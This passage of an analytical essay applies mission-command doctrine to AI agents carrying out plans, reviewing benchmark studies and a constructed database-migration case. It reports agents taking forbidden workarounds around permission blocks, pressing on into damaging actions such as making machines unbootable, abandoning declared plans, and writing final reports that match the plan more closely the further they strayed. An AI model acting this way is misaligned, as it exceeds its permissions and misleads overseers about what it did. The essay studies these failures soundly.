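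Better communications make it easier for senior commanders to interfere. CHACR warned in 2023 that constant awareness of the situation and closer legal scrutiny threaten mission command. An American colonel gives an example in Small Wars Journal. Enemy mortars were hitting allied troops, and he fired back, with an observation post less than 500 metres away. A general who was not there asked over the radio whether any Americans were under fire. When the colonel said "Not yet, sir", the general ordered him to stop because the decision was not the colonel's to make.

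The colonel sees this as a symptom of a culture that contradicts its own doctrine. He may be right, but we have only his account. The general's question suggests a rule that commanders on the spot could fire only to protect Americans. If there was such a rule, it was a boundary, and the colonel is really objecting that it was drawn in the wrong place.

### Critics and defenders since 2024

The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) described the U.S. Army as biased towards centralisation and argued for restoring trust in mission command. Some recent critics would rather change the doctrine. The Australian Defence Force now places command on a spectrum from mission command to what it calls *prescriptive command*, though it keeps a "bias" towards mission command. Miller supports the change and thinks the coming decades will require more centralisation, especially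 in fighting along coasts, where armies, navies and air forces must work together.

One of Miller's reasons is that sensors and networks have narrowed the difference between what commanders and subordinates know. The other is that giving units more freedom helps them adapt but makes it harder for them to coordinate, for which Miller cites the economists Wouter Dessein and Tano Santos. In Ukraine, according to the analyst Jack Watling, a successful attack goes through fixed stages. Drones survey a sector, drones and artillery isolate it, and heavier fire then wears down the defenders and pins them in place. Tanks and infantry can close in only after that. A unit that attacks too early is likely to be wiped out.

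The point about coordination is strong, but coordination does not require detailed orders for everything. A commander can forbid the infantry to advance before a signal and still let them choose their route. The point about knowledge is weaker against a capable enemy, as Miller partly concedes, because such an enemy will jam the networks or feed them false information. If the link fails, headquarters also can't correct its detailed orders.

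Miller also cites work by Chanuwas Aswamenakul, Paul Smaldino and Tyler Marghetis on the trade-off between speed and quality in decisions. They associate centralisation with speed and decentralisation with quality, whereas Samuels expects intent-based orders to be faster. Both can be true, because one person decides faster than a committee that has to agree, but ten captains who each decide for themselves don't have to wait for a committee or headquarters.

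Mission command still has defenders. The Centre for Army Leadership (2024) calls decentralised command "fundamental" to the British Army's way of fighting. *Paying the Mission Command Bill* objects to the new Australian vocabulary because the Australian Army already uses "mission command" to cover everything from "detailed" to "guided" command. On this view, General George Patton was still practising mission command when he spent 90 minutes directing vehicles in a traffic jam at Avranches in August 1944.

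A definition that broad can't be wrong, since it covers whatever a commander does. In practice, both sides want officers who can use either kind of order, and the defender reserves detailed orders for much the same situations as the critics do, such as breaching a minefield, marching a large force along several routes or commanding unfamiliar subordinates.

The "bill" in the title refers to the defender's more useful point, that commanders have to create trust beforehand through training, education and shared experience. Training lowers *m* in the inequality, so an army can make the third premise true over several years instead of assuming it. Training reduces *c* less reliably, because ten excellent captains can still block the same road.

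### Remedies and when they backfire

A clear statement of intent can do harm if the intent is wrong. The Wavell Room (2020), a British military website, raises this problem with the British Army's principle that subordinates have an "absolute responsibility" to act to achieve their superior's intent. If the superior has misunderstood the situation, a clear statement may send everyone confidently in the wrong direction, while a confused one would at least have prompted questions.

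Every remedy has some condition of this kind, and it depends on what caused the gap:

| Gap | Cause | Remedy | When the remedy backfires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Someone could find the missing fact in time | Collect it and send it to whoever decides | The fact changes before the report arrives, or the reports overwhelm the people who need them |
| Knowledge | Only the executor will be able to see the fact | State the intent and leave the decision to the executor | The executor cannot judge what they see, or the intent rests on a mistake |
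| Knowledge | Nobody can know the fact yet | Postpone the choice and prepare for more than one answer | Preparation takes longer than the warning allows |
| Alignment | The executor misunderstands | Explain the purpose and test it with a backbrief | The order contains several purposes and does not show which matters most |
| Alignment | The executor lacks skill | Train them, and give detailed orders meanwhile | The detailed orders continue after the executor has learned |
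| Alignment | The executor wants something else | Change the rewards and narrow the freedom | The new limits signal distrust to people who were already willing |
| Alignment | Several units need to act together | Fix the timings and boundaries between them | One unit is late and the others may not adjust |
| Effects | Conditions change or an opponent reacts | Allow local adaptation within boundaries | The executor cannot see the damage elsewhere, or nobody can undo it |
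| Effects | The plan's theory of cause and effect is wrong | Report back and revise the intent | The executor has to act before an answer can arrive |

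## Where AI agents fail when they carry out plans

An AI agent is a language model that acts on a goal or a plan using software tools, such as a web browser or a command line. It takes one step, receives the result and chooses the next, until it reports that it has finished or reaches a limit.

Agents now do a good deal of real work in this way, though often with human help. According to the newsletter The Rundown AI's summary of a September 2026 OpenAI report, the company's researchers were using agents more for troubleshooting and monitoring research runs, and results on longer, more complex tasks had improved. But people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours, and the success figures excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes.

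Unlike such figures, benchmark studies can show why agents fail or need help, because their designers hide a fact, block an action or record the agent's plan. None of the studies below uses Bungay's terms, so sorting their results by gap is an interpretation, and some failures would fit under two gaps. Most also tested models that newer ones have since overtaken, so the percentages may no longer apply, though the kinds of failure probably do.

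### Missing facts and unasked questions

A bug report that leaves out the error message creates a knowledge gap for whoever has to fix the bug. In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) created such gaps on purpose by having a language model shorten 500 reports of real software bugs, removing much of the technical detail. Agents then worked from the full report, the short one alone, or the short one with a simulated user who had the full report and could answer questions.

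When the instructions required them to ask, all six models fixed significantly more bugs than they did from the short report alone, up to 74 per cent more. Claude Sonnet 4's success rate was 89 per cent of what it achieved with full reports, and Llama 3.1 70B's was 54 per cent.

Agents did much worse when they had to decide for themselves whether to ask. When Claude Sonnet 4 was told only that it could ask if anything was unclear, it failed to ask questions on 44 per cent of the short reports and asked unnecessarily on 8 per cent of the full ones. Qwen 3 Coder never asked, even when it was told that asking was critical to success. With moderate encouragement, Llama asked questions on 91 per cent of the short reports and 95 per cent of the full ones, so whether it asked depended little on whether information was missing.

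The better agents asked for roughly the information that Moltke thought an order should contain. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and then asked around four questions, mostly about things it could not find out for itself. When Qwen 3 Coder had to ask, it immediately asked around six questions, including some it could have answered by reading the code.

Newer models had the same difficulty in a harder test. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) built 300 tasks that each lacked three to five necessary facts. One database task was to count "quick pit stops" without a definition of "quick". Agents either received all the facts at the start or had a tool for asking a simulated colleague for them. The table gives the percentage of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

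| Model | Database tasks, facts supplied | Database tasks, agent has to ask | Software tasks, facts supplied | Software tasks, agent has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0 | 5.3 | 67.3 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 17.3 | 67.3 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7 | 35.3 | 84.7 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7 | 39.3 | 69.1 | 9.4 |

Much of this collapse occurs because an agent could pass only if it obtained every missing fact, and on the database tasks Claude Opus 4.6 obtained 61 per cent of them. If a task lacks four facts and the agent has an independent 61 per cent chance of obtaining each, it gets all four 14 per cent of the time. Three attempts would then include at least one success 36 per cent of the time, which is close to the 39 per cent in the table. So an agent can ask most of the right questions and still fail most of the tasks. The designers also kept only tasks that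 agents could hardly ever pass by guessing, whereas guessing succeeds more often in ordinary work.

Asking all the questions before starting would not have solved the problem, because most of the gaps became apparent only once the agent looked at the data. When Claude Opus 4.6 had the task description and the simulated colleague but no access to the database, it obtained only 11 per cent of the missing facts. A backbrief would not have revealed those gaps either, since neither side yet knew there was anything to ask.

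A late answer can still be useful if it concerns a detail. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports that clarifying the goal lost nearly all its value once an agent was 10 per cent through a task, while information about the inputs stayed useful until roughly halfway. An agent can often insert a missing number later, but if it has misunderstood the goal, it has usually already built on the mistake.

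In both benchmarks, somebody already knew the missing fact and would supply it at once if asked. The results therefore give little evidence about how agents handle facts that change while they work or that nobody knows yet, where asking would not help.

### Do agents keep to the plans they declare?

An agent with all the facts it needs can still leave the plan, which is an alignment gap if whoever approved the plan wanted the agent to follow it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, measured how often this happens. For each task, a model first chose one of four planning modes:

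- **Predefined:** write a complete list of steps and follow it without changes.
- **Sequential:** carry out one step at a time and revise the rest of the plan in light of the result.
- **Hierarchical:** divide the task into subgoals and hand them to separate workers.
- **Search:** write several rival plans, try each from the beginning, and let a judge model pick the best attempt.

The model also wrote a plan. In one condition, a general-purpose agent received this plan as text and chose its actions one at a time, so it could ignore the plan. In another, software enforced the chosen mode by controlling what the agent did next. The researchers tested DeepSeek-V4, Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 on four benchmarks: ALFWorld, which simulates household chores in text; Mind2Web and WebArena, which involve using websites; and SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks.

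A plan counted as kept if the agent carried out every checkable step in the declared order, even if it took any number of extra actions in between. Without enforcement, agents kept 12 to 45 per cent of their plans on three of the benchmarks, depending on the model, and 42 to 68 per cent on WebArena.

Agents were less likely to follow every step of a long plan than of a short one. On the household chores, DeepSeek-V4 did so for 37 per cent of plans with four or five steps and 21 per cent of those with six or seven. A constant 80 per cent chance of following each step would produce nearly the same figures, so these results don't suggest that the model became less reliable at each step as its plans grew. Gemma 4 dropped from 50 per cent to 5 per cent, which is much too steep a fall for a constant chance per step to explain.

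It is also hard to judge whether an agent has followed its plan. Two people who independently assessed 100 of the household runs disagreed about 29 of them, and the automatic check agreed with each person about as well as they agreed with each other. An agent can also be right to leave its plan. If it plans to get a tomato from the fridge but takes one it sees on the counter, the check counts the plan as broken, whereas Bungay would call this local adaptation.

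Task success is therefore a better test of whether the departures did harm. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4, in per cent.

| Benchmark | Plans kept without enforcement | Success without enforcement | Success with the declared mode enforced | Success with the best single mode for all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 27.4 | 48.0 | 72.1 | 91.8 (search) |
| Mind2Web | 44.6 | 3.8 | 5.1 | 5.7 (search) |
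| SWE-bench Verified | 25.4 | 36.0 | 41.5 | 44.2 (hierarchical) |
| WebArena | 67.9 | 47.2 | 46.0 | 58.0 (search) |

Enforcing the declared mode raised success in 10 of the 12 combinations of three models and four benchmarks. The largest gain was Gemma 4's, from 15 to 56 per cent on the household chores. Oota and colleagues emphasise DeepSeek-V4's larger rise, from 48 to 92 per cent, but that came from using search for every task, whatever mode the model had declared.

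Search also gets up to four attempts at each task. To allow for this, the researchers ran an agent without a plan three times and had the same judge pick its best attempt. Search still did better, by 12 to 38 percentage points on ALFWorld and 15 to 23 on WebArena, so the extra attempts explain only part of its advantage.

The results are weaker evidence that agents should simply obey their plans. Enforcing a mode also gave the agent more machinery, such as a planner that revised the remaining steps or a set of separate workers. Predefined mode is the closest of the four to a detailed order because it forbids changes, but it was best in only one of the 12 combinations. DeepSeek-V4 succeeded at 56 per cent of the household chores when it used this mode for all of them, against 48 per cent without enforcement and 84 per cent in hierarchical mode. Most of the possible improvement therefore came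 from organising the work differently rather than from following a list more strictly.

The models were not good at choosing a mode either. Their choices did no better than assigning modes to tasks at random in the same proportions.

Following a plan is also worth less when the plan is poor. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) examined 21,120 runs of a software agent with four models and eight variations of its plan. A standard plan helped the agent fix more bugs, and periodically reminding it of the plan reduced departures from it and improved results. But a poor plan led to worse results than having no plan.

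Oota and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no relation between a judge's rating of a plan and success on the household chores. This may be because they had few bad plans to compare. In all but one of the groups they rated, plans averaged more than 2.4 out of 3.

Users may not notice when an agent departs from its plan, because they tend to read its final report and not the full record of what it did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared plans, actions and reports in 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects.

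The reports mentioned only about one action in eleven, whether or not a person later had to correct the work. That may be fine, since a good summary leaves out routine steps such as opening files. More worryingly, the further the agent's actions departed from the plan, the more closely its report resembled the plan. The measurement is rough, because the model that extracted plans from the agents' prose invented about a fifth of the steps in a sample that the researchers checked by hand. If the pattern is real, a developer who reads only the report is most likely to be misled in the sessions where the agent did not follow the plan.

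### Agents that carry on regardless

An effects gap opens when an action fails or the goal turns out to make no sense. *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would notice such problems in 90 tasks on a simulated desktop computer. The paper defines *blind goal-directedness* as pursuing a goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. In 30 tasks, the goal was contradictory or impossible. Another 30 left out something important, so they fit the knowledge gap better. The last 30 looked harmless until the agent opened the files involved, for example when a user asked it to share meeting notes that also contained private remarks.

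In one contradictory task, the user asked the agent to protect confidential files by giving everyone full access to them. The order stated its purpose, but the method defeated it. Under Moltke's third rule, a subordinate who understood the purpose would have questioned the method, but agents often changed the permissions anyway. In another task, the user asked for a 20,000-gigabyte disk partition, far more than the disk could hold. After failing in the normal interface, some agents tried more powerful commands, which occasionally left the machine unable to start.

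Across nine models, agents set out to take the undesirable action in 81 per cent of the tasks and completed it in 41 per cent. When goals were contradictory or impossible, they set out to take it in 87 per cent of tasks and completed it in 29 per cent, partly because some of these tasks couldn't be completed. Claude Opus 4 set out to take the undesirable action least often, in 63 per cent of all tasks, compared with 86 per cent for GPT-5. Two small models seldom completed it, but only because they weren't capable enough. The researchers designed the tasks to provoke this behaviour and refined them in pilot runs, so agents must behave this way much less often with ordinary requests.

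More recent models still carry on when they are stuck. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave eight models software repair tasks with an obstacle, such as a file the agent had no permission to change. For each obstacle, they defined what an agent would have to observe before it could know it needed outside help. The agent could always end its run honestly by submitting its work as unverified.

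In 98.6 per cent of the runs that needed outside help, the agent gathered enough evidence to know that it needed help, on average after seven or eight steps. It then made another 39 tool calls on average. Only 20 per cent of the runs ended within ten steps of that point, and 34 per cent continued to the 80-step limit.

In 4 per cent of these runs, the agent tried to get round the obstacle in a way it had no permission for, always after it had enough evidence to stop. These agents were crossing boundaries to reach a goal they could not properly reach without help, whereas a captain who keeps looking for another way up the hill may be showing initiative.

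The models differed widely. The two GPT-5.6 models never reached the limit and made about 10 or 11 further calls, while Kimi K2.5 reached it in well over 70 per cent of its runs. Gemini 3.5 Flash attempted a forbidden workaround in 18 per cent of its runs, and no other model did so in more than about 4 per cent. Carrying on regardless is therefore a tendency of particular models, probably because of their training, rather than of agents in general.

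Giving agents a tool to hand the problem to a person reduced the share of runs that reached the limit from 34 to 7 per cent. It also caused a few agents to give up too soon. In ten runs with a temporary fault, the agent asked for help and submitted no repair, although the system would have recovered after two failed calls.

### When the agent has the plan and the facts

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) isolated mistakes in execution by removing the need for planning and outside knowledge. Each model had a list that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. On each turn, it received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn. But within 15 turns, even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs.

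The models also became less accurate per turn as the task went on. To find out why, the researchers replaced some of a model's earlier answers with wrong ones. The more errors these earlier answers contained, the more the model made at turn 100. A long record without errors hardly reduced the accuracy of very large models, but errors in the record still did.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, did much better. Versions of Qwen3 with reasoning switched on were no less accurate at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add up more than six numbers. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80 per cent accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4. If GPT-5's errors were equally likely at every step, that accuracy would mean about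 one mistake in 9,750 additions.

These mistakes fit the alignment gap, since the model did something other than what the plan required, but they came from a lack of skill. Telling the model what the total was for would not have made its addition more accurate. The test was also stricter than most real work because a wrong running total looks just like a right one. In programming, by contrast, a failed test can reveal a mistake in the code while there is still a chance to fix it.

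### Is an agent's failure rate constant?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, developed the usual way to describe how agents cope with longer tasks. It measures a task's length by how long a person takes to complete it. An agent's *50 per cent horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for METR's results in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). A longer task has more steps that can end the attempt, so perhaps an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human working time. If its 50 per cent horizon is *h*, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then:

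2^(−t/h)

This is the same formula that described how long enemy guns stay in place, and under it the horizon is a half-life. An agent with a one-hour horizon would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and reach 80 per cent success only on tasks of about 19 minutes or less.

Ord withdrew this explanation in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a more flexible curve, which replaces *t*/*h* in the formula with (*t*/*h*)^*k*. The failure rate is constant if *k* is 1 and falls as the task goes on if *k* is smaller. The estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. With a 50 per cent horizon of one hour, these values imply the following chances of success:

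| Length of task | Constant failure rate (k = 1) | AI agents (k = 0.6) | People (k = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 89% | 79% | 70% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Agents should do better than Ord's first model predicts on tasks beyond their horizon, and worse on shorter ones. Nobody knows how long a task agents can complete 99 per cent of the time. Ord points out that another curve, which fits the data slightly better, gives an answer 20 times as long.

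A falling curve also doesn't prove that an agent becomes more reliable as it works. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that differences between tasks can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of four. Each kind has a constant failure rate, but the pooled rate falls from 33 per cent in the first hour to about 18 per cent an hour between the fourth and eighth hours, because nearly all the long tasks that agents complete are easy.

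Zhao separates the two explanations by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the failure rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task. In the example with hard and easy tasks, the pair of one-hour runs and the single two-hour run both have a 48 per cent chance of success. If the failure rate fell during a task, the two one-hour runs would be riskier, because both hours would be first hours, when failure is more likely. If the rate rose, they would be safer.

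METR's data show no clear evidence of a falling rate for any model. For five leading models in an earlier release of the data, pairs of runs succeeded together so often that the rate seemed to rise. In a later release, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times. Zhao's method assumes, among other things, that long tasks are harder than short ones only because they are longer, and nobody can check that assumption with these data. The apparent rise could also mean that human working time is a poor measure of how hard a task is for an AI agent.

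To settle the question, researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths. The addition test did this, and the models that answered without reasoning became less accurate as they went on. But that result may not apply to four hours of programming, which is a very different task from adding numbers.

Readers can use METR's curve to estimate how often an agent finishes a four-hour task without settling this dispute, but the cause of the failures matters more when deciding where to put a checkpoint. If agents become less reliable as they work, the later steps need the most checking, whereas if tasks simply differ in difficulty, it would help more to identify the hard ones before handing them over.

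## Which remedies carry over to AI agents

Long before anyone built agents from language models, AI researchers argued about how closely a machine should follow its plan. Much of the early work used Shakey, a wheeled robot that the Stanford Research Institute studied from 1966 to 1972 (Nilsson, *Shakey The Robot*, 1984). Shakey could drive between rooms, push boxes with a bar and take television pictures. A radio link connected it to the computer that planned its actions.

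### How Shakey checked its plan

A program called STRIPS wrote Shakey's plans, and another called PLANEX supervised their execution. STRIPS used descriptions of what each action required and what it would change. To push a box through a door, for example, Shakey had to be in the same room as the box, and the door had to lead to the right place. According to *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972), PLANEX had to determine at every step whether the plan had produced the expected results so far, which part of it still needed doing, and whether that part would work in the world as it now was.

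PLANEX could answer them because it worked backwards from the goal. For action *i* in a plan of *n* actions, let Pᵢ be the conditions the action needs and Aᵢ the facts it makes true. The conditions for the whole rest of the plan, from action *i* onwards, are then:

Kᵢ = Pᵢ ∪ (Kᵢ₊₁ − Aᵢ)

In words, the rest of the plan will work if the robot can carry out action *i* now and everything the later steps need is either already true or will be made true by the plan in time. The last set, Kₙ₊₁, is the goal. Before each step, PLANEX looked for the latest point in the plan whose conditions were all true and continued from there. If the goal was already true, it stopped. If no point qualified, it ran STRIPS to make a new plan. The programmers stored these conditions in a triangular grid. In *Triangle Tables*, Nilsson (1985) proposed this grid as the basis of a general language for programming robots.

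Fikes (1971), in *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS*, describes how this should work when Shakey has to push three boxes together and its map is wrong. Shakey drives towards the first box, bumps into a box that is not on the map, photographs it and tries again. The first box is not where the map shows it, and another picture shows that it is already next to the second. PLANEX therefore skips the step of pushing those two together. Then Shakey finds the door to the third box closed. PLANEX can no longer resume the plan at any point, so STRIPS plans a detour through another room. Once the third box has arrived, PLANEX returns to the original plan for the final push.

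This is local adaptation toward a fixed goal, and it copes well with missing or mistaken facts. It does less for the effects gap, because PLANEX checked only conditions in the plan or the goal. If Shakey had knocked over a lamp on the way, every check would still have passed. Fikes and his colleagues considered making a new plan after each step, which would have removed many of the difficulties of execution, but they rejected it as "too costly".

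### Programs or resources

The anthropologist Lucy Suchman objected to the idea that plans control action. *Plans and Situated Actions* (Suchman, 1985), a report that became an influential book two years later, begins with two navigators. The European charts a course and tries to stay on it. The navigator from Truk, in the Pacific, sets off towards an island and responds to the wind, waves and stars as they come. He can point to the island at any moment but cannot describe his course. Suchman argued that all purposeful action, including the European's, is basically like the Trukese navigator's. People consult a plan as they go, and its vagueness is an advantage because the details have to depend on circumstances. She compares a plan to a map, which helps a traveller without controlling where they walk, in a passage from the book that Svein (2023) quotes in *planer og situert handling*.

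Her main evidence came from watching people use a photocopier with a computerised help system. Two users who wanted four copies of a three-page document put in only the first page, as older copiers required. The sensors detected a document, the display showed an instruction to press Start, and the machine made four copies of page one and showed a message that the job was finished. The users took each new instruction as confirmation that they had done the previous step correctly. When they put in page two, the system was still waiting for them to remove the original, and neither they nor the machine could continue. Every automatic check had passed, because the sensors could detect that a document was present but not that it had two more pages.

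*What are plans for?* (Agre and Chapman, 1988; journal version 1990) describes the dispute in terms of two ways to use a plan. A machine can run the plan as a program, doing only what it spells out, so the planner has to be clever and foresee everything. Or the machine can read the plan as a person reads directions, using its surroundings to work out what the words refer to. Agre tested this with a one-sentence description of the way from his flat in Boston to the subway. The description omitted a detour around a fence and named a street that had no sign. Three people who did not know the area all found the station because they already knew how streets, hills and corners work.

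Agre and Chapman also mock systems that make a new plan only after something has gone wrong, which they compare to "waiting for your car to hit something before bothering to change direction". That is a bit unfair to PLANEX, which checked before every step and could take advantage of a box that was already in place, though it could recognise only the opportunities that its conditions described. One alternative was *universal plans*, which store a response to every possible situation in advance. Chapman later summarised Matthew Ginsberg's objection that there are far too many situations to store.

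An agent built on a language model can read a plan the way Agre and Chapman wanted. A manager can give it a purpose in ordinary words, which nobody could do with STRIPS. But the agent can misunderstand those words, whereas PLANEX did not have to interpret terms like "next to".

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his early work on nanotechnology, has proposed that some AI systems write competing plans, others judge them, people choose one, and further systems carry out limited parts of it. The systems that write plans would then have no power to carry them out, and the systems that carry them out would have no say in approving them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that developers could prevent such systems from colluding by giving them different knowledge and restricting how they communicate.

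Drexler's division looks a lot like the one Bungay attacks, Taylor's division between people who plan and people who do, but it does not require anyone to withhold the reasons for the plan. An agent that receives only its list of steps is as helpless as the captain with the detailed order who finds that the bridge is too weak. An executor that also knows the purpose can adapt its method, while a separate system or a person decides whether a larger change still serves that purpose.

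### Moving the customer records

In another constructed case, a company has to move 200,000 customer records to a new database before its licence for the old one expires. An agent drafts a plan to copy the records, convert them to the new format, clean up old records and switch the billing system over. The operations manager approves the plan.

While copying, the agent finds 1,200 pairs of records with the same name and email address. Nobody had known about them, so this is a knowledge gap. Some customers have registered twice by mistake, while others need two accounts, such as a bakery that wants a separate bill for each shop. A detailed instruction to merge matching records would have combined the bakery's accounts. If the agent is told the intent, that every customer should receive a correct bill, it can see why the difference matters but still can't tell which pairs to merge.

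The agent can adapt here by copying both records unchanged and listing the pairs for someone who knows the customers. Suppose a wrong merger costs $60 to untangle and a leftover duplicate costs $2 to merge later. If the agent thinks there is a probability *q* that two records belong to one account, it should merge them only if:

60(1 − q) < 2q

Merging has the lower expected cost only when *q* is above about 0.97. At 0.90, the expected cost is $6.00 for merging and $1.80 for leaving the pair alone, so the agent should not merge.

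The next instruction is to "clean up old records", by which the manager meant that the agent should archive the old database once the move was complete. The agent could instead delete the records of customers who have not ordered anything for years, which would open an alignment gap. More detail is the best remedy, because the manager knows what should be done and can write it in one line. Giving a reason may not be enough, because "so that we stop paying for storage" is as good a reason for deleting the records as for archiving them somewhere cheaper. Leaving the choice to the agent would be the worst option, since it may not be able to reverse a deletion and nothing in the database shows what the manager meant.

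A backbrief would catch the mistake if it were concrete. The manager would intervene immediately on reading "I will permanently delete the records of 41,000 customers who have not ordered since 2021", but "I will clean up the old records" would only repeat the ambiguity.

Finally, the conversion runs without errors and all 200,000 records arrive. But the new format treats customer numbers as ordinary numbers, so 004170 has become 4170. The billing system searches for all six digits, so it can no longer find the one customer in ten whose number starts with a zero. The company is about to lose a tenth of its invoices, even though the agent did what the plan required.

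More detailed conversion instructions would not have helped, because whoever wrote them didn't know how the billing system looked customers up. Stating the intent helps because it gives the agent a reason to produce some trial bills, a step missing from the plan. If a fault affects a fraction *f* of customers, trial bills for *n* of them will reveal it with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. Fifty trial bills would reveal this fault 99.5 per cent of the time, but a fault affecting one customer in a thousand only 5 per cent of the time. The agent could probably compare every old bill with its new version overnight, which would be too much work to give to a clerk.

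PLANEX would have accepted the faulty conversion too, unless someone had made correct bills part of the goal. The manager should set that goal before the work starts. The agent's job covers the new database, so it may then restore the missing zeros there, but it should not rewrite the billing software, which another team maintains.

| Problem | Fix in advance | Leave open | Stop and ask |
|---|---|---|---|
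| Unexpected duplicates | Search the data for duplicates before approving the plan | How to store and list the doubtful pairs | Before merging any pair the agent is not almost certain about |
| "Clean up old records" | What the phrase means and which records have to survive | The order in which to archive them | Before deleting anything permanently |
| Conversion that breaks billing | Matching old and new bills as a condition for switching over | How to repair the conversion | Before changing the billing software, or if some bills still differ |

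The answers differ because the manager, the agent and the other team each know something the others don't, and because some mistakes are much harder to reverse than others. The same conditions determine when a captain should adapt on her own.

### Restating the task to a farm robot

*As You Wish* (Zuzuárregui and Carpin, 2026) describes a system close to both an automatic backbrief and Drexler's division of roles. A farmer tells a robot what to do in ordinary language. One copy of Claude Sonnet 4 writes the plan, and another, which never sees that plan, translates the same request into a specification in temporal logic, a notation for what has to happen and in what order. Software then generates sample sequences of actions that would satisfy the specification, and GPT-5, from a different company, judges whether they match the farmer's request. If GPT-5 approves them, a *model checker*, a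 program that searches every possible run of a plan, tests whether the plan can violate the specification. The system sends errors back to the model that seems responsible, with up to ten retries.

The researchers tried 14 missions five times each. The system succeeded in 24 of 25 attempts with explicit requests and 19 of 25 with vaguer ones, such as those asking for a "low" temperature instead of one below 30°C. It also succeeded in all 20 attempts at requests from working farmers, who never used complicated conditions. It detected 16 conflicts and resolved ten. One came from a request for two carbon dioxide readings "of two trees next to each other", which could mean one reading per tree, two per tree or two taken between the trees. GPT-5 rejected the first interpretation, and the specification model corrected itself.

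These results are encouraging, but the study did not run the same missions without the checks, so it doesn't show how many of the successes were due to them. The tests also took place in simulation.

In the most instructive failure, a farmer asked for a 300-foot row of seeds in a field that measured about 285 by 275 feet. The models had those measurements but planned the row anyway, which would have taken the robot out of the field. This was apparently part of a mission that scored five out of five. The plan matched the farmer's mistaken request, and a backbrief can miss a mistake that the executor and the superior share. A standing rule against leaving the field would have caught this one, and Zuzuárregui and Carpin conclude that such systems need to check limits of this kind on every mission.

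In an army, the person who gave the order hears the backbrief. GPT-5 had only the farmer's words and some background, so it could check the specification against his words but not against what he had in mind. The system can also show its sample sequences to a person. Reviewing them for a five-step mission would take a farmer perhaps a minute, and the check seems well worth doing before a heavy machine starts moving.

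### Published intent and a named lead

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested written intent and named responsibility in teams of agents. In one task, a manager agent divided the work of building a program among eight coding agents. The program had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions were to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient, with treatment costing $4,000 and discharge $500. No program could do both, because the test set contained 28 sepsis cases among 100 patients, and treating just 27 of them and discharging everyone else would cost an average of $1,445 per patient.

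A single agent given this dilemma mostly leaned towards catching cases, but teams of the same model often did not. The team using Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7, and five or less for two weaker models. On another task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So a manager can't predict how a team will behave from watching one agent, or from how the same team did on a different job.

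The researchers then tried remedies and compared the results with the ordinary team. Averaged across the models, having the manager agent set out the safety requirements in a document raised the share of cases caught by about 15 percentage points. Naming one coder as safety lead, with authority to change any file, raised it by 26 points. Doing both raised it by 32 points and was the only remedy that reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, and neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety.

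Transcripts suggest why having a lead helped. Coders in ordinary teams kept to their own modules, so they were less likely to run the finished program on real data and discover that it missed sick patients. Those who did notice were less likely to fix it. Differences in how often teams tested the program, found the fault and fixed it accounted for about three-quarters of the lead's benefit but only 6 per cent of the document's. The document seems to have worked by making every agent more cautious. This kind of statistical analysis can't prove the mechanism, and it explained much less on the news task. The evidence that appointing a lead helped is stronger, because the researchers controlled which teams had one.

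Shattuck's company commanders also had a written intent that many never consulted. In both experiments, the document alone was not enough. For the record migration, this suggests that if several agents share the work, one should be responsible for whether the bills are right and have permission to look at everything that affects the bills.

The experiment gives less evidence about whether the teams served their principal's intent. Srinivasan and colleagues took the single agent's choice as their standard, and a program that treated everybody would have a perfect safety score at $4,000 per patient. The order gave two purposes without ranking them, like the one that defeated the major in Spohn's story. A good subordinate would go back and ask which purpose comes first, but the scores did not measure whether the teams did this. All the models came from Anthropic, so teams of other companies'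 models may behave differently.

### Reasons, rules and permissions

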